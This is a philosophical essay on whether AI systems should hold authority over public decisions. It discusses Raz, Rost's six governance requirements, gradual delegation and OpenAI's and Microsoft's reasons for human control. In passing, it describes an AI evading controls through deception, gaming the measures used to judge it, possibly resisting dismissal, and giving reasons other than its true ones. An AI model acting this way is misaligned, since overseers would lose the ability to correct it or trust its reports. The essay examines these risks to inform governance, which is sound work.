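Several of the objections depend on what AI is like now. A moral agent is someone who can understand moral reasons, act on them and be responsible for failing to. If a future AI became one, it would understand what a refusal means for a patient, take that into account, and be able to defend its decision or regret it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument would then no longer apply, because the AI would be deciding for reasons. Susienka's would lose most of its support, though she would still ask whether people should hand over a duty they owe to one another. Objecting on that ground would take a further argument, because people already hand such duties to strangers. When a family pays a nurse to look after a dying father, the nurse's care still has worth even though the duty was the family's. If an AI could care in the same sense, the remaining difference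 would be that it isn't human, and it's hard to see why that alone should matter.

Being human might matter because people share a vulnerability that the AI lacks. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want judges who could themselves end up before a court. An AI might understand poverty perfectly without ever having to fear it, so it would need something to lose to meet their condition. Taylor's objection to automated sentencing would still partly apply if the AI were a moral agent. A Norwegian tourist is a moral agent and may be appalled by a burglary in Kuala Lumpur, but she lacks the standing to condemn the burglar on Malaysia's behalf. The AI would need that standing too, though perhaps a legislature could grant it.

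The objection from democratic legitimacy would apply even if AI had moral agency. Ministers, doctors and professors are moral agents, and none of them may rule merely because they know best. Moral agency could strengthen the objection. An AI with interests of its own might favour them without noticing, which is the bias Christiano finds in human rulers. People might also have obligations to it, so switching it off after a bad year could wrong the AI as well as help the public.

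It would also be hard to know whether an AI had become a moral agent, because a system can produce a convincing apology without regretting anything. A claimant who couldn't tell whether the regret was real would be much like the resident in Lazar's town, who can't check whether the woman giving her orders is really a litter constable.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz set out one account of legitimate authority, the *service conception*, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, someone has authority over you on a matter if you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working it out for yourself.

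A driver, for example, has reason not to kill anyone. If she is less likely to kill someone by keeping to the posted limit than by judging each bend herself, the agency that sets the limit has authority over her speed. Its directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons. If she obeyed only when she agreed, she would be relying on her own judgement again and would lose the benefit.

This argument doesn't require the agency to be elected or human. If an AI sets safer limits, the driver has the same reason to follow them. A benefits office likewise has reason to follow an AI if doing so means it more often pays people what the law entitles them to. So on Raz's account, the argument for AI authority gets stronger as AI improves.

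Raz also limited authority to matters on which acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might predict better than a woman can which of two men she would be happier with, but this gives it no authority to choose her husband. A cancer patient has good reason to leave the dose of a drug to whoever calculates it best, but whether to spend his last months in treatment or at home is for him to decide, even if he is likely to regret his choice. This limit stays the same however well the AI decides.

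Raz had individuals in mind, and it is less clear that the exception covers a town that would rather choose a worse school itself than have an AI choose a better one. One voter among 20,000 has very little influence, so she would lose much less than the patient. But the town's voters together would lose control over something that shapes their lives, and many people care about living in a place that governs itself. If the exception extends to them, it protects some collective decisions, though probably not routine ones such as buying office supplies.

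On Raz's view, general authority is also harder to establish than the proposal assumes. He thought authority varied with the person and the subject. The government's judgement about drug safety, for example, might not bind an expert pharmacologist. An AI that is better at most judgements has no authority over the rest, so someone would have to show its superiority field by field.

Stephen Darwall, whose notion of recognition respect Susienka uses, objected that Raz's test gives people only a reason to follow advice. Someone who is hopeless with money might do much better by obeying a financial adviser in everything, and would be foolish not to, but the adviser would still have no right to demand obedience or punish him for disobeying. Criminal sentences and tax bills are demands. On Darwall's view, an AI that passed Raz's test would be an excellent adviser, but something else would have to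 give it the right to make demands. A vote of parliament might do so, which leads back to the objection from democratic legitimacy.

### When people can't judge the authority

Somebody also has to be able to apply Raz's test. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. Central bankers know more than legislators, but legislators can hire economists, see whether inflation is on target and replace the governor. Rost calls this kind of gap bounded, and calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the authority's actions well enough for such checks to work.

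To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional mandate, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Human institutions keep authority over everything outside the mandate, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must regularly renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system sincerely tries to carry out its mandate, so no failure can be due to the AI pursuing its own goals. Rost then applies six requirements, treating each as necessary.

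| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its decisions? | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see, question and penalise what it does? | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
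| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Some of these failures occur together. In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for the lack of another. A central bank, for example, can be secretive but still have to answer a committee's questions. Under a radical gap, however, citizens can't assess the AI's justifications, evaluate its performance or contest its decisions, all for the same reason. Adding committees doesn't help if none of them can follow what they are overseeing.

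Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising defence of AI authority, since people can follow an authority with a good record even when they don't understand its reasoning. But a very capable AI might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate how people would measure its record. Suppose a government judges its AI by the unemployment rate. The AI may know far better than any minister which ways of lowering that rate leave people no better off, and the government would then have to ask the AI whether the rate was still a good measure.

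Rost may exaggerate how much people need to understand. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A passenger who could never design a railway timetable can see that two trains are due on the same track at the same time. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow. An AI might reach a decision by reasoning that no one could follow and then justify it in a way that people could check. This would work for the timetable and probably for a benefit claim, but not for a pension reform whose effects take 40 years to appear.

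The finding on domination is also hasty. Republican theorists object to an unchecked capacity to interfere in people's lives, and intelligence alone doesn't confer that capacity. A chess program can be far better than every human player without having any power over them. An AI gains power over people when they put it in charge of something, or when it can get past their controls by deception or manipulation. Rost assumes a system that could get past those controls, and the objection to such a system is strong. If people could reliably confine the system, the objection would depend on how much they had put it in charge of.

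Rost considers the complaint that a ruler nobody can understand was bound to fail requirements drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements, so the framework can't simply be rigged. This is fair, but it won't persuade someone who accepts the outcome-based argument and never agreed that citizens must be able to follow a decision. The point about measurement is a stronger objection to that person's view, because the outcome-based argument also needs someone who can tell whether the outcomes are better.

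### What it costs to keep people in charge

The invented agency shows how much the argument from results gains as AI improves. With 120 staff errors and 40 AI errors in 1,000 decisions, the balance point for *w*, the weight of the wrong of having a machine decide, was 0.08. Now let the AI's errors fall to 5. The agency would avoid 115 errors by switching, so

1,000*w* = 120 − 5 = 115, that is, *w* = 0.115.

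| AI errors per 1,000 | Balance point |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.115 |
| 0 | 0.12 |

The AI now makes one-eighth as many errors as before, but the balance point has risen by less than half. Even a flawless AI would raise it only to 0.12, the staff's own error rate, so further progress will persuade only people whose *w* lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

Keeping people may add fewer errors than this, since staff can use the AI's advice. If that brought their errors down to 30 per 1,000, keeping them would add only 25 errors per 1,000, and the balance point would drop to 0.025. But staff get close to the AI's record mainly by following it. Beyond some point they would only be signing its decisions, with all the failures of human review, and claimants would bear a few extra errors for very little benefit.

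The ceiling of 0.12 also assumes that the right answer is one that people could have found. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are about patients in intensive care. Forty of those whom the staff treat as well as any human team could still die, because their condition changes faster than anyone can react. The AI would save all 40 as well as avoiding the 115 errors. If each death counts as much as five wrong decisions, then

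1,000*w* = 115 + 5 × 40 = 315, that is, *w* = 0.315.

With advanced AI, the benefit lost by keeping people in charge has no fixed limit, since it depends on how much AI can do that people can't. Even someone who puts *w* at 0.2 should now switch to AI. But this applies only when the AI has to make the decision itself, as it would if a drug needed adjusting every second. If an AI discovers a better drug, doctors can prescribe it, and patients get the benefit without losing a human decision. The same is true of many of the gains people hope for from advanced AI, such as cures and cheaper energy, so these gains give little support for handing over authority.

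### Many small delegations

Suppose a parliament makes 100 kinds of decision. Each year it votes to hand three of them to an AI that clearly makes them better. The debates are open, the votes are fair, and the voters approve each time. After 30 years, parliament makes only ten of them. It is hard to point to a vote that was a mistake, yet the country barely governs itself any more.

Rost describes how an AI could come to have general authority. Legislatures see the AI succeed at one task and sensibly give it another. In a pandemic or a financial crash, it might act beyond its mandate and do so well that parliament approves its actions afterwards. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague, so there will be good reasons for an AI responsible for flood defences to have a say over housing.

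One could reply that a parliament that delegates is using its power, just as a woman who hires an accountant, a gardener and a lawyer still runs her own life. This is convincing as long as the parliament, like the woman, can dismiss its delegates and manage without them. After 30 years, though, the parliament may have no officials who know how to set a flood barrier's height, and its voters may not have had to think about floods since they were young. Later delegations differ from early ones because handing over the 90th kind of decision removes some of the knowledge and habits that people would need to take back the other 89.

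The calculation with *w* can't account for this loss, because it treats each machine decision as a separate wrong of fixed size, and the loss depends on how many other decisions people have already given up. To assess it, a legislature would have to review all its delegations together, perhaps by voting every ten years on the whole list, with the option of taking some back.

A stricter remedy is a constitutional limit that an ordinary majority can't remove. Rost favours something of this sort, along with crisis procedures agreed in advance and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. But such a limit stops people from doing what they have voted for, which also restricts self-government. John Stuart Mill addressed a similar problem when he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom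 to give it up for good. The same reasoning supports forbidding delegations that nobody can reverse, especially since they would bind people not yet born, but it doesn't support forbidding those that the next parliament could easily undo.

### Four ways to limit the authority

A state that wanted the benefits of AI could start by reserving certain decisions for people. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from American administrative law, which deals with agencies that know more than the legislators who created them and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but the lessons apply to other decisions too. Congress must be very clear when it authorizes an agency to decide a question of major importance, and Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need to stay with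 humans or under their close direction.

The arithmetic suggests which decisions a state can reserve for people without doing too much harm. Keeping judges in charge of criminal sentencing adds at most the errors that judges make, while keeping doctors in charge of every second of intensive care could lead to many deaths. People can also lose control of a decision that is still formally reserved for them. If a parliament debates every proposal to go to war but has followed the AI's advice the last 40 times, it may have no more real control than the benefits referee with five minutes per case.

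Under another arrangement, the AI could decide almost anything, but people would keep the power to withdraw its authority. The Roman republic did this with its dictators, who received sweeping powers in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, for example, took office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost points out that a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow Romans and had to live among them afterwards. A superintelligent AI would have to accept a dismissal that it could otherwise avoid. It might accept because it wanted to, perhaps having concluded that it needs people's trust to govern well, or because engineers had made resistance impossible. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee either in a system that capable.

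As with Diella, the state would also need people who could take over. The invented agency could keep its staff in practice by giving them 50 of every 1,000 cases, chosen at random. With error rates of 12% and 0.5%, this would cause about

50 × (0.12 − 0.005) ≈ 6

extra errors. Those six people could fairly complain that they had paid for everyone else's insurance. It would be kinder to have staff decide the 50 cases on paper while the AI's decisions took effect. Staff might take this less seriously, but pilots train in simulators and seem to learn a good deal.

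People could also set the ends and leave the means to the AI. Similarly, American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest". An AI with that instruction would be choosing the ends itself. Even with a clear goal, such as halving road deaths, an AI could ban motorcycles, put a camera in every car or close country roads at night, each of which sacrifices something the goal didn't mention. The AI would therefore need a list of things it may not trade away and, like Diella with the apprentices, would have to refer any other conflict to people.

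Caputo thinks procedure can make up for some of what overseers don't understand. Courts that can't judge an agency's science can still check that it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and respond to comments, which brings in knowledge the agencies lack. An AI could meet the duty to respond better than any agency, because it could answer every one of a million comments. It's harder to be sure that an AI has given its true reasons, since GPT-4o changed its reasons but kept its decision in the war-crimes appeal. Caputo hopes that research into how AI systems work will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. If so, AI could become easier to oversee than an agency, at least until people could no longer follow its reasoning.

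Finally, each person could decide whether to accept the AI's authority. This suits Raz's account best, since people differ in how much they would gain from following an AI and in what they want to decide for themselves. Someone could let it manage their pension and diet but not their religion. Anyone who keeps a human decision-maker bears the extra risk of error themselves, so nobody else can complain of being sacrificed for a principle they don't share. But the arrangement can't cover a speed limit, a list of patients waiting for livers, or a dispute in which one party wants a judge and the other wants the AI. It also doesn't prevent a gradual loss of self-government. If most voters privately asked the same AI how to vote and followed its advice, the AI would be governing the country without any legal authority.

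These arrangements work better in combination. People can withdraw the AI's authority only if they still know how to decide, and reserving some decisions for them keeps them in practice. Voters also need views about ends in order to set them, and they are unlikely to develop those views if they have left everything else to the AI. On the evidence so far, there is a good case for giving AI wide authority over means, where people can check the results. The case for general authority is much weaker, mainly because mistakes would be hardest to undo in the fields where people can't check the results.

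### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reasons for human control

Two developers have recently explained why people should stay in control of their models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Under a new principle, models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet these aims, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

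Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models appeared in September. It is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Woollacott reports that the draft's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the revised version from 2027.

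Most of Microsoft's stated reasons are about consequences. It cites the hacking campaigns and, as MediaPost reports, calls containing and controlling superintelligence one of the greatest challenges that humanity has faced. If engineers met that challenge, these reasons would no longer apply. The draft's opening premise, that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece 2026), looks more like a principle, but it is about whose interests count and doesn't settle who should decide. Children matter more than their school's timetable software, and that is no reason to let them write the timetable. If an AI would serve people better than they serve themselves, the premise supports letting the AI decide. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls for advanced AI to stay "within limits" and for humanity to stay in control. This suggests the company may value control for its own sake,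 but it would need to explain why.

OpenAI's reasons are more mixed. It explains faithfulness to human intent as helping people pursue what matters to them. This resembles Raz's idea of service, although Raz was concerned with the reasons people have and not just with what they want. OpenAI also values human agency, which it describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This comes closer to a non-consequentialist reason, but the wording fits both the view that agency matters only because people usually know their own interests and the view that a life should be a person's own to lead. Only the second view would still support human agency once an AI knew people's interests better than they did.

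Neither document has much on who may rule whom. A model can follow its instructions faithfully and still keep refusing people who claim benefits, because the benefits agency gives the instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands, but OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which everyone else may direct its models. Microsoft's consultation is a step towards the notice-and-comment process that American agencies must follow. However, an agency can be sued for ignoring an important comment, while Microsoft can publish its code unchanged whatever the public's comments are.
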